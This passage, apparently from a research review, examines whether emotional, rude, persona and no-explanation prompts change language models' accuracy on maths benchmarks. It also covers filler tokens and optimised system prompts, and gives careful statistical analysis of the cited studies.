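LLaMA 2 and Vicuna could not do these problems with any of the phrases. GPT-3.5's score rose by 2.6 points with encouragement and 1.6 with criticism, and fell by 6.0 with provocation. With 250 problems, the standard error of a single score is 3.1 points, so neither gain is evidence that the wording helped, and the loss is a little under two standard errors.

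Accuracy also varied widely between phrases of the same type. The best provocative phrase scored 62.0%, which means the other five averaged 48.6%. This 13-point gap is larger than any gap between the three types, so the exact wording probably mattered more than whether a phrase encouraged or provoked.

GPT-3.5 made its largest gain on a task that involves following seven objects as people swap them. Its score rose from 20.4% to 33.4% with encouragement, 41.0% with provocation and 36.3% with criticism. Since these opposite attitudes all helped, attitude is unlikely to be the reason. LLaMA 2's results on the same task suggest that the added phrases helped by making readable answers more common. LLaMA 2 scored 2.4% with the original prompt and between 11.6% and 14.5% with the added phrases. Guessing among seven options would score about 14.3%, so the original score must have been low because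 most responses contained no readable option. The added phrases raised it to roughly the level of guessing.

Models can also fail to give an answer after criticism. Chen, Peng and colleagues show examples in which GPT-3.5 analysed a hard problem but gave no final answer. Such a response earns no marks, even if the analysis is sound. They compare this behaviour to a person avoiding a task for fear of mistakes.

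They also report that the gains were largest on tasks of medium difficulty, as psychologists would expect of people. This is true of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, but GPT-3.5 gained more from encouragement on hard tasks (3.3 points) than on medium ones (2.5 points).

### Threats, insults and praise

Users sometimes advise being rude to a model, and one small study seemed to support them. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in maths, science and history. The model scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference equivalent to two questions.

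Dobariya and Kumar repeated their test in February 2026 and the gap almost vanished, with accuracy of 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) also reports a larger test of four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. They added two extreme tones, praise and threats. The praise called the model "the smartest and most knowledgeable one I have known", and one of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you".

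The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding a sentence to each question. The polite sentences, such as "Please answer the following question", are roughly the closest this experiment has to a neutral rewording. The rude sentences included "I doubt you can even solve this", which expresses doubt.

| Model | Polite | Praise | Rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
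| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +2.1 | −10.4 | +1.6 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | −1.3 | −4.3 | −2.6 | −11.1 |

Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dobariya and Kumar call some of these small changes statistically significant, but for these two models they compared ten runs on the same 570 questions. These changes would probably recur on those questions but might not carry over to others. A score of 90% on 570 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points, the same as the largest change for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

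The two cheapest models, however, scored lower with extreme wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 10.4 points with praise, and GPT-5-nano lost 11.1 with threats. Both losses are about six standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb, and several times larger than the change produced by a polite formula. So extreme wording can lower a score by more than neutral rewording does, though whether praise or threats do more damage depends on the model. Doubt mixed with mild rudeness had no consistent effect.

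Some of the lost points may come from replies that gave no answer, not from wrong answers. The prompt in the 50-question test asked for the letter alone, with no explanation. If the larger test did the same, a model that responded to the threat instead of choosing a letter would get no credit. The results are also weak evidence about maths. High-school mathematics was among the five subjects most sensitive to tone for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with gaps of 18 to 23 points between the best and worst tones. But each subject had only ten questions, so a gap of that size is about two questions.

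Other recent studies also found small effects in most models:

- *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-4o's scores for ten runs on 570 questions. With praise they ranged from 88.1% to 89.3%, and with very polite wording from 87.7% to 89.8%. The two averages were 0.2 points apart, much less than the variation between runs of the same prompt.
- *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, the reverse of the 50-question result. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect on any task.
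- In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), emotional additions changed factual accuracy by less than 2%. The smallest changes came from additions that expressed insecurity, at 0% for those that people wrote and 0.033% for those that a model wrote.

The most useful results for maths come from *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models with a short emotional sentence before each GSM8K question. Without the sentence, the models scored 94 to 95%. A happy sentence raised all four scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points. An angry one lowered three of them by 0.2 to 0.4 points and the fourth, from GPT-OSS, by 1.8. A change of 0.2 points is about three questions out of 1,319, though the direction of the results is consistent with encouragement helping.

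The 1.8-point drop was the largest change in 24 comparisons (four models, each tested with six emotions). It is about 2.7 standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. If all 24 differences were due to chance, the largest would be at least that big roughly one time in seven.

Zhao and colleagues also tested paraphrased questions, on which the models scored 1.3 to 7.8 points lower than on the originals. In nearly every case, paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy more than adding an emotion to it did. The paraphrases were not entirely neutral, because each emotion had its own set. All four models did worst on the "surprise" set, losing 6.6 to 7.8 points. Since four unrelated models lost about the same amount on the same text, the most likely reason is that some of the paraphrased problems had become unclear or no longer had the original answer.

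### The confidence a model reports

A model generates a statement such as "I am 90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its response, and that statement can change without any change in accuracy. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student asked three small models 100 questions each. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, rated how much every response hedged, including its own, on a scale from 0 to 4. On questions of opinion, the average rating was 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats and 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer with "no maybes". On questions of fact, it fell from 0.81 to zero. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right, so it shows only that prompts can make models sound more confident.

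Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, measured the confidence and accuracy of three models on sets of ten questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. In one version, the model answered the ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. On expert-level physics, GPT-4o estimated 71% and got 41%. On college biology, it estimated 97% and got 95%. Its confidence fell as the questions got harder, but by much less than its accuracy did.

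In another version, the model made the estimate without answering, and a separate prompt asked for the answers. This brought GPT-4o's estimate for expert-level physics down to 58%, while its accuracy stayed at 41%. All three models gave higher estimates when given an expert persona and lower ones when given a layman persona, but their accuracy remained similar.

Xu and colleagues used prompts about different people to measure accuracy and confidence, so their result is not clear evidence that a persona changes reported confidence but not ability. To measure accuracy, they told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To measure confidence, they described someone called A, who was an expert or a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. A low estimate for a layman is a sensible prediction about laymen and doesn't show that the model became less sure of itself.

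Their test of personas that specified race, gender and age is cleaner because the model estimated its own score while in the role. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet gave estimates below their actual accuracy for every group, while GPT-4o's estimates stayed closer to its accuracy. The answers changed little, so a persona can change reported confidence without much effect on the answers. However, Basil and colleagues found that low-knowledge personas lowered some models' science scores. Neither study used questions from a maths benchmark.

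An informal experiment posted on a web forum found a far wider gap between reported confidence and results. The author, who has no research training, gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems without code or a calculator. The first used two three-digit numbers, and each later problem added one digit to both numbers, up to fourteen digits. Claude put its chances at 92% for three digits, 15% for six and less than 0.5% for eight or more. It solved the first four problems, up to six digits, and gave up on the rest.

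The author then told Claude not to doubt itself, because another instance had solved all twelve problems, which raised its score to 6 or 7. In the final prompt, the author also told Claude to make a full effort, not to estimate, and to solve each problem by two methods and resolve any disagreement between them. With this prompt, Claude solved all twelve, including problems it had given itself less than a 1% chance of solving. The author reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

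The sample is very small. The author ran each test four times, discarded the run that looked most like an outlier and averaged the other three, which can make results look steadier than they are. The author also gives two different scores for the prompt with encouragement alone, 6 to 7 in one place and 4 to 6 in another. If the lower range is right, encouragement may have added nothing. The author did not test a neutral extra sentence for comparison. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 often answered the longest problems without showing their working, and the author could not rule out that they had used a hidden calculator.

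Still, the experiment suggests that doubt could lower a model's score by leading it to skip problems. In the first test, Claude made no errors on the problems it finished and lost marks only on those it didn't attempt. Encouragement might help a model that would otherwise give up, but have no effect on GSM8K, where models nearly always attempt an answer. Testing this would require counting abandoned problems separately from wrong answers. Claude scored twelve out of twelve, though, only when the prompt also told it to work through every problem twice and check the results.

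## Why does asking for no explanation cost so much accuracy?

GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 63 points when Chen and colleagues told it to give no explanation, a far bigger change than any remark about confidence produced. A model without hidden reasoning does most of a long calculation in the text of its explanation, so telling it to skip the explanation can remove the calculation too.

### How written steps help

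Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *FineMath*, tested models on 1,584 primary-school word problems in Chinese. In one of them, a school buys 120 books and gives 40% of them to the upper grades. It divides the rest between the middle and lower grades in the ratio 5:3, and the question is how many the lower grades get. The solution takes three steps, each of which needs the result of the one before:

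1. The upper grades get 120 × 40% = 48 books.
2. That leaves 120 − 48 = 72 books.
3. The lower grades get 72 × 3/8 = 27 books.

Given only the question, GPT-4 wrote out these steps and answered 27. When the prompt added "Do not explain the reason", it answered 36.

A language model runs the text so far through the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the problem is. Each layer works on the results of the layers before it, so steps that depend on one another have to happen in successive layers. If a problem needs a long enough chain of these steps, the model runs out of layers before it reaches the answer.

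Writing a result down avoids this limit. Once "72" is in the text, it enters the model at the first layer, and the model can use every layer for the one calculation left. If the model has to answer immediately, it must work out 48, 72 and 27 while it processes the question and produces the first number of its reply. GPT-4's wrong answer, 36, is half of 72, so it may have found the number of remaining books and then split them evenly, though one reply isn't enough to tell.

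If models use their written steps in this way, damaging the steps should make the answers less accurate. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models continue from altered reasoning on maths problems. Planted arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%. Missing steps reduced it by about 10%, and superfluous steps by at most 6%. So the models were relying on the numbers in the text, and the amount of text mattered much less. The planted errors affected larger models far less, perhaps because they could redo a step and notice that it was wrong.

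### From worked examples to "step by step"

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning for safety purposes, credits the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to Reynolds and McDonell (2021), Wei and colleagues (2022), and Kojima and colleagues (2022). Wei and colleagues put solutions with their intermediate steps into the prompt, and accuracy on maths problems rose sharply. Kojima and colleagues then raised accuracy without any worked examples by adding "Let's think step by step".

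In experiments by Kong and colleagues, that sentence raised GPT-3.5's GSM8K score by only 3.6 points. Forbidding steps removed 63 points, and the different prompts and graders don't seem enough to explain such a large gap. The likely reason is that chat models already write out steps for a word problem without being asked, so asking for them changes little, while forbidding them removes steps that the baseline score depended on.

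The benefit of written reasoning also depends on the subject. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combines an analysis of published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning produced consistent, substantial gains on maths and other tasks that involve manipulating symbols by fixed rules, and much smaller gains on other tasks. On MMLU, models were almost as accurate when they answered directly, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

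According to the same paper, much of the gain comes from carrying out symbolic operations correctly, which a dedicated equation solver does even better. Banning explanations should therefore reduce accuracy much more on GSM8K than on a history exam. Someone who looked only at the average over all of MMLU could miss most of the loss.

### Four ways of asking for less

Requests for a shorter answer can mean different things. The table applies four such requests to the problem of the 120 books. GPT-4 wrote the replies in the first and third rows, and the other two are invented examples.

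| Instruction | Reply | Is there working before the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Give no steps | "36" | No |
| Keep the steps short | "48, 72, 27" | Yes |
| Give the answer, then explain it | "36", followed by steps that lead to 27 | No |
| Hide the steps from the user | "27" | Yes, in text the user doesn't see |

Short steps keep the intermediate results and drop the prose around them, so they needn't reduce accuracy much. GPT-4's solution to the book problem was three calculations and a closing sentence. On the hardest problems in the set, GPT-4 got 62% right with replies about a quarter as long as those of ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model that got 25% right. The comparison shows that good solutions can be brief, but because these are different models, it doesn't show what would happen if GPT-4 wrote even less.

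Brevity lowers accuracy when the model leaves out a number it needs later and can't work out without writing it down. Missing steps reduced accuracy only modestly in the tests by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, which suggests that even small models can fill in some steps themselves. How many they can fill in presumably depends on how much a model can compute in one pass, so a reply style that works for a large model may be too terse for a small one.

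Asking for the answer first is more misleading, because the response looks like a full solution. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give the answer to the book problem and explain why. It answered 36, then worked correctly through 48 and 72 to reach 27, but did not return to its first answer. The explanation came too late to affect that answer. Liu and colleagues report no overall accuracy for this prompt, so its average effect on their problems is unknown, but by the account above it should reduce accuracy about as much as asking for no steps at all.

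The last instruction, to hide the steps, works only if the model can write them somewhere the user doesn't see. A reasoning model can write them separately from its reply, and a developer can also build an application that removes them before displaying the answer. An ordinary chat model from 2023 can write the steps only in its reply, so in practice it skips them when asked to hide them.

### The loss grows with the number of steps

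Liu and colleagues labelled every problem with the number of steps it needs, so their results are a good test of this explanation. They gave GPT-4 each problem by itself, with "Do not explain the reason", and with the single word "Answer".

| Prompt | One step | Two steps | Three or more | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83% | 77% | 62% | 73% |
| "Do not explain the reason" | 81% | 69% | 34% | 59% |
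| "Answer" | 80% | 65% | 36% | 58% |

The ban on explanations lowered accuracy by 2 points on the 408 one-step problems, which is less than one standard error. On the 588 problems with three or more steps, it lowered accuracy by 28 points, or about ten standard errors. Roughly three quarters of the correct answers GPT-4 lost were on these longer problems.

Errors at each step add up, so accuracy would fall somewhat on longer problems under any prompt. If GPT-4 got each step right 81% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 53% of three-step problems. It solved 34% when told not to explain. Some of the problems have more than three steps, which would lower the expected figure, but GPT-4 solved 62% of the same problems when it wrote out the steps. That is more than the 57% the same calculation predicts from 83% accuracy per step. So the extra loss comes from having to do the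 steps together.

Ending the prompt with "Answer:" lowered accuracy as much as explicitly banning explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the word encourages the model to respond without reasoning. This is plausible because language models learn from text, and in exercise books and answer keys a bare number often follows that word. An experimenter who adds "Answer:" to keep replies tidy may therefore suppress explanations by accident. If the persona prompt ends that way and the baseline doesn't, the experimenter will wrongly blame the persona for the drop in accuracy.

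These figures probably understate how much accuracy falls when a model writes no steps. When the word "Answer" was added, GPT-4's replies were three times as long on the hardest problems as on the easiest, so some of them must still have contained working. Other models also reasoned through difficult problems when told to give only the answer. Harder problems have more steps to write down, which would explain the longer replies more simply than Liu and colleagues' speculation that a reply's length reflects the model's "confidence".

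### Answering at once in newer models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used a stricter test. Greenblatt gave the model ten example problems with bare answers, followed by a prompt with the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the number.

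The 907 test problems are mostly easy ones from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school competitions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Preventing it from reasoning first therefore halved its score, even though it is a far stronger model than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

When asked for no explanation, Opus 4.5 still correctly answered how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, with the problem statement repeated five times (a variation explained below). The answer is a standard product, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. But it got the number of three-digit palindromes divisible by 11 wrong. There are only eight, though finding them takes a short search or a little algebra. A model may know the first pattern from its training, whereas the second problem seems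 to require intermediate work.

Greenblatt also gave the models more text to read without letting them write any reasoning. One version of the prompt repeated the problem several times, and another added filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. The table shows the effect of repetition.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
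| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% |

Repetition had no effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but added about 6 points for the strongest models. For Opus 4.5, the gain would be 2.6 standard errors if the two runs were independent. Greenblatt compared the runs problem by problem, which gave stronger evidence, with a *p*-value of about 0.0000006, equivalent to five standard errors.

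Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy to 51.0%, and 300 words of dummy Latin worked equally well. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation in parallel. But at each layer, a later token can use only what earlier tokens computed at lower layers, so filler can't make the chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers. Written steps can, because the model feeds each written result back in at the first layer. Reasoning raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 45 points, while filler raised it by 6.

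A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that the longer prompt may simply have made the model treat the question as one where a correct answer was expected, a possibility that matters for every kind of prompt in this field. Greenblatt tested this by promising Opus 4.5 filler tokens "to give you extra space to process the problem" and then not supplying any. The model scored 45.8%, five or six problems better than with no promise. When Greenblatt supplied the filler but called it a distraction, the model scored 51.1%, which indicates that the tokens themselves made the difference rather than encouraging words about them.

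The benefit may be limited to arithmetic. On generated sums with five to seven operations, repeating the problem ten times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 59.8%, a larger gain than on the competition problems. Greenblatt also found gains on word problems, but notes that these could come entirely from the arithmetic in them. Filler can also lower accuracy, for unclear reasons. With counting to 100 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same sums fell from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem improved it.

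Greenblatt had to assemble a new set of problems because the older ones no longer measured reasoning. Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% on MATH and past AIME papers without written working, and it did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised the answers. On those benchmarks, a no-explanation instruction could appear to barely reduce a recent model's accuracy, since the model can recall an answer without working through the steps.

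### Why the skill is improving

Between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share of problems solved at once more than quadrupled. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this skill to how well a model has learned to predict text in its first training. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token *i* | the tokens before it) )

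Here *N* is the number of tokens in a sample of text and *P* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI found that models that had lower perplexity before later training reason better without writing out steps.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between perplexity and accuracy without an explanation. Newer models tend to be better in many respects at once, so the correlation can't show on its own that perplexity is what matters. The link is still plausible, because a model predicting the number after an equals sign in someone else's algebra has to do in one pass whatever steps the writer left out, and training rewards it for getting the number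 right.

Some changes to a model's architecture also help, according to OpenAI. One of these, the looped transformer, addresses the limit described above by running the text through the same layers more than once, which fits more dependent steps into each token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design.

The loss of accuracy from a no-explanation instruction should therefore shrink first on problems with few steps, where GPT-4 already lost almost nothing, and stay large on problems that need more steps than the model can manage in one pass.

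### When the model reasons out of sight

A reasoning model works out its answer before the visible reply begins, so an instruction to give no explanation usually affects only the reply. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with reasoning available and 45.2% without it. When a user asks for just the number, accuracy could be close to either figure, depending on whether the hidden reasoning is switched on.

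The best available measurement is of the opposite instruction, to think step by step. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight models in *Prompting Science Report 2*, a Wharton School study, asking each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per condition. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, though their answers became more variable. According to the abstract, these models gained most if they didn't already work in steps by default. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer to respond.

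If asking for visible steps adds almost no accuracy, the steps can't be contributing much, so leaving them out should reduce accuracy only slightly. This is an inference, because Meincke and colleagues didn't test a ban on explanations, and they used science questions, not maths. A ban could still reduce accuracy if it also shortened the model's hidden reasoning. Experimenters can check this by comparing hidden token counts under the two prompts. Many providers report these counts even when they don't show the text.

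### Lost reasoning or a lost answer?

A no-explanation prompt can also lower a score by making answers harder to extract, as probably happened to GPT-3.5 on MMLU. These marking failures produce different evidence from errors caused by the loss of reasoning.

On *FineMath*, asking for no explanation lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 2 points on one-step problems but by 28 on the longest ones. This fits lost reasoning, which should hurt long problems much more than short ones. A grading program that can't read bare answers should hurt both about equally, so it is an unlikely explanation for the 28-point drop.

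In another experiment, Liu and colleagues turned their problems into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4's overall score fell from 73% to 62%, even though it could now guess. The same comparison shows a loss of 16 points on one-step problems, 17 on two-step problems and only 2 on the longest. Lost reasoning doesn't produce that pattern, so in this case something about the options or the marking must have lowered the score.

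A more direct check needs no new responses from the model. The experimenter takes full solutions that the program has marked correct, cuts each one down to its final number and runs the program on them again. Any drop in the score comes from the program, because the model had already done the reasoning. Answer-first replies need a further check, because GPT-4's reply about the books is marked wrong if the program takes the first number and right if it takes the last. Marking such replies once by the first number and once by the last would show how often the explanation contradicts the answer.

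The loss of reasoning now looks like enough to explain GPT-3.5's score of 18.8% on GSM8K. In Greenblatt's strict format, the model solved 10.9% of the easy competition problems and 6.7% of the generated sums. Those problems differ from GSM8K's, but a score under 20% is quite believable for a model of that generation answering immediately.

On MMLU, tempting wrong options may also have helped to push GPT-3.5 below the 25% expected from guessing. The book problem illustrates their effect. With the options 72, 48, 27 and 80, GPT-4 correctly chose 27. When Liu and colleagues replaced 80 with 36, GPT-4's earlier wrong answer, the model chose 36. This is a single problem, but an experimenter could test the whole MMLU maths set by replacing the tempting options with random ones. If GPT-3.5's successors then scored well above 25% without explanations, the tempting options would be the cause. If they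 still scored below 25%, the cause would more likely be the marking.

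## Do these prompts matter on contest problems and for models that reason before answering?

Most of the experiments so far tested human-written personas on school problems or multiple-choice exams. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write the prompts, and tested them on AIME and HMMT contest problems. A prompt describing a confident olympiad expert barely changed the score, while one asking for raw thoughts, doubts and dead ends raised it by 7 points.

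### A model that writes prompts

The experiment uses two models, a writer and a solver. The writer produces system prompts, the solver tries the problems with each prompt, and a program marks the answers. The solver's accuracy is the writer's reward. After each round, reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce prompts like those that scored well. The solver never changes, so any improvement has to come from the prompt. In the main experiment, both models start as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model with no separate stage of hidden reasoning.

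The writer always got the same request for an effective system prompt for competition maths, which included the line "Instruct the model to think and reason like a human". In each round the writer produced 16 prompts, and the solver tried all 30 AIME 2024 problems once or twice with each prompt.

The reward stayed flat, and so did accuracy on AIME 2025, which the researchers had kept for testing. The same method raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5% on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about wording and format.

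The writer's maths prompts were full of praise for the solver. One from before training included the instruction "Solve with confidence, clarity, and mastery". After 500 rounds of training, the writer described the solver as "MathMaster Pro" and "unshakable in the face of difficulty". The researchers sampled four prompts from each stage. On AIME 2025, the solver averaged 45.2% with the prompts from before training and 46.2% with those from after it, compared with 47.0% with no system prompt.

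### How much of the variation is chance?

Gao and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the variation in measured accuracy into two parts. Suppose *N* prompts are each tried on *K* problems with *M* responses per problem, and *V* is the variance of the *N* measured accuracies. Its expected value is

E[*V*] = ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) Σₙ (1/*K*) Σₖ *p*ₙₖ(1 − *p*ₙₖ)/(*KM*) + (1/*N*) Σₙ (*p*ₙ − *p̄*)²

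*p*ₙₖ is the probability that the solver gets problem *k* right with prompt *n*, *p*ₙ is that prompt's true accuracy over all problems, and *p̄* is the average accuracy over all prompts. The first term is random variation among responses, which shrinks as the total number of responses, *KM*, grows. The second term is the true difference among system prompts, which more responses can't change.

Take 16 prompts, 30 problems, 8 responses to each problem and an accuracy near 47%. The first term is then at most

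(15/16) × 0.47 × 0.53 / (30 × 8) ≈ 0.00097

and its square root is 3.1 percentage points. It reaches that size only if every problem is equally hard for the solver, and it is smaller if the solver nearly always solves some problems and nearly never solves others. Even so, most of the persona effects in the earlier studies would disappear in noise of about 3 points. If all 16 prompts were equally good, the best of them could still appear to beat the average by 5 points or so.

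The training rounds were even noisier. Chance variation could reach 8.8 points with one response per problem and 6.2 points with two, so the writer's rewards mostly reflected luck. To detect a true difference of 1 point between two prompts at two standard errors, an experimenter might need about 660 responses to each of the 30 problems under each prompt.

Other evaluations show the same noise even when the prompt stays the same. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), repeated runs of Qwen3-Thinking on AIME 2025 scored from 73% to 90%, a gap of five problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports spreads of about 3 to 8 points on AIME for small reasoning models.

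### Different problems favour different prompts

Adding problems reduces chance variation, but Gao and colleagues found that it also shrinks the true differences in average accuracy among prompts, because a prompt that helps on one problem may hurt on another. In an invented example, a model using prompt A solves an algebra problem 70% of the time and a geometry problem 40% of the time, and with prompt B the rates are reversed. The prompts differ by 30 points on each problem, but both average 55%.

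The researchers also trained the writer separately on each of ten AIME problems. The reward rose most on the problems where the starting prompts differed most. So prompts can matter a lot for a particular problem but make little difference to the score on a whole contest.

The true differences were also small because all the starting prompts that the paper prints for AIME describe an expert problem solver in some form. Their similar scores are evidence that different ways of praising the solver work about equally well, but not that all system prompts do.

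### The prompts that won

Gao and colleagues' remedy, p1, trains the writer on very few problems. They estimate how much the prompts differ in true accuracy on every pair of AIME 2024 problems, then train the writer on a pair where the difference is large. The last two prompts in this table came from training on two such pairs, and the expert prompt came from training on all 30 problems. The scores are percentages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

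| System prompt | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.03 | 54.38 | 40.68 | 27.89 | 42.50 |
| Confident olympiad expert | 47.24 | 54.58 | 40.26 | 27.04 | 42.28 |
| Raw, verbose thinking | 54.01 | 62.24 | 45.42 | 29.40 | 47.77 |
| Confused, error-prone human | 50.10 | 57.24 | 42.34 | 28.27 | 44.49 |

With 64 responses to each problem, the expert prompt's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to four more correct responses out of 1,920. The raw-thinking prompt gained 7.0 points on the same contest, which is at least four standard errors when counting only random variation among responses. The confused-human prompt gained 3.1 points there, or about 1.9 standard errors, and its average gain over the four contests was 2.0 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. The raw-thinking and confused-human prompts both beat the baseline on all four contests.

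The expert prompt describes the solver as "highly skilled, precise, and rigorous", requires elegance, and tells it to speak with confidence. The best prompt also begins by describing the solver as skilled, but it requires an unedited stream of thought: "Include every idea, dead ends, alternative approaches, confusion, doubts". The remaining prompt, which doesn't describe the solver as competent, tells it to sound like "a confused, slow, and imperfect human", include wrong guesses and wrong calculations, and give the answer only at the end.

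The confused-human prompt scored higher than no prompt, and the expert prompt scored lower, which is the reverse of what we would expect if a competent, confident persona helped. Two prompts that both call the solver skilled scored almost 7 points apart, so the claim of skill can't explain the gap.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. The expert prompt also discourages brute force, which may be the surest way to solve some AIME problems. And it tells the solver to admit when it can't find a solution rather than guess, which may have lowered the score because an admission earns no marks.

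The search was also biased towards human-like thinking, because the writer's request specified it. That may be why messy human thought came up, and a different request might have led to a better prompt of another kind. But the same request also produced the expert prompts, so it didn't favour messy thought over expertise in advance, or the reverse.

Training on two problems is also risky. When the researchers trained on only one, the reward rose but the prompts generalized poorly, and one of them lowered the AIME 2026 score to 51.25%. The raw-thinking prompt was the best of five produced by this method. If all five were equally good, picking the top scorer would add a little over 1 point by luck, far less than the 7-point gain. The prompt also raised scores on three contests besides AIME 2025, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. It also improved the performance of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct,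 a larger model in the same family.

Some system prompts barely affect accuracy. GEPA, a method that revises prompts by reflecting on the solver's mistakes, produced a prompt containing a worked solution to one training problem and the line "Final answer must be 23". The solver still scored 46.87% on AIME 2025 with this prompt, giving only three fewer correct responses than with no prompt.

### Did the winning prompts work by making the solver write more?

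Both winning prompts forbid skipping steps, and the better one asks the solver to be verbose. The obvious explanation is that they produced longer reasoning, but this is an inference, because Gao and colleagues report only the maximum response length, 16,384 tokens, not the actual lengths. Responses over the limit scored zero, so the gain came despite a rule that would have worked against a verbose prompt.

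Other experiments make the explanation plausible but incomplete. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) tested system prompts ranging from one that encouraged skipping steps to one that asked for every step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 when its reasoning was of intermediate length, and so did DeepSeek-V3 on AIME. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length hardly mattered on problems a model nearly always or nearly never solves. On problems it sometimes solves, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as a usual correct solution or slightly shorter. If both findings apply here, asking for more reasoning helps only a model that tends to stop too early.

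The best test of whether accuracy depends on a response's length or its content comes from models trained only to predict text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of the response and let the model continue. When Olmo-3-7B's response began with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, and its average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. But some other openings produced responses twice as long as the "Okay" ones and had lower accuracy than the unmodified model. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, the "Okay" responses were still more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

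They traced the effect to the training text, where "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning traces used late in Olmo's training. To test the link, they retrained the model on text in which "chicken" replaced "okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 with "Chicken" as the opening word from 2.4% to 37.2%. After a similar edit, "Think duck duck goose" became about as effective an instruction as "Think step by step".

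This suggests a version of the author theory that fits the contest results better. A prompt may work by evoking a kind of document, such as scratch work or a published solution. People who write elegant solutions have usually made their mistakes already, in scratch work nobody else sees, so a model told to write like them may skip the steps needed to solve the problem. This is speculative for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because Wang and colleagues tested response openings in untuned models, not personas in a system prompt.

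The raw-thinking prompt seems to have helped by getting the solver to backtrack, and the doubt the solver expressed was probably incidental. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) took eight responses to each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct model and had GPT-4o label what each response contained. On the same problem, responses that voiced uncertainty were right 9 points less often than those that didn't, while responses that corrected an earlier step were right 8 points more often. These are correlations, and GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling, which may have biased its labels.

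### Models that already think aloud

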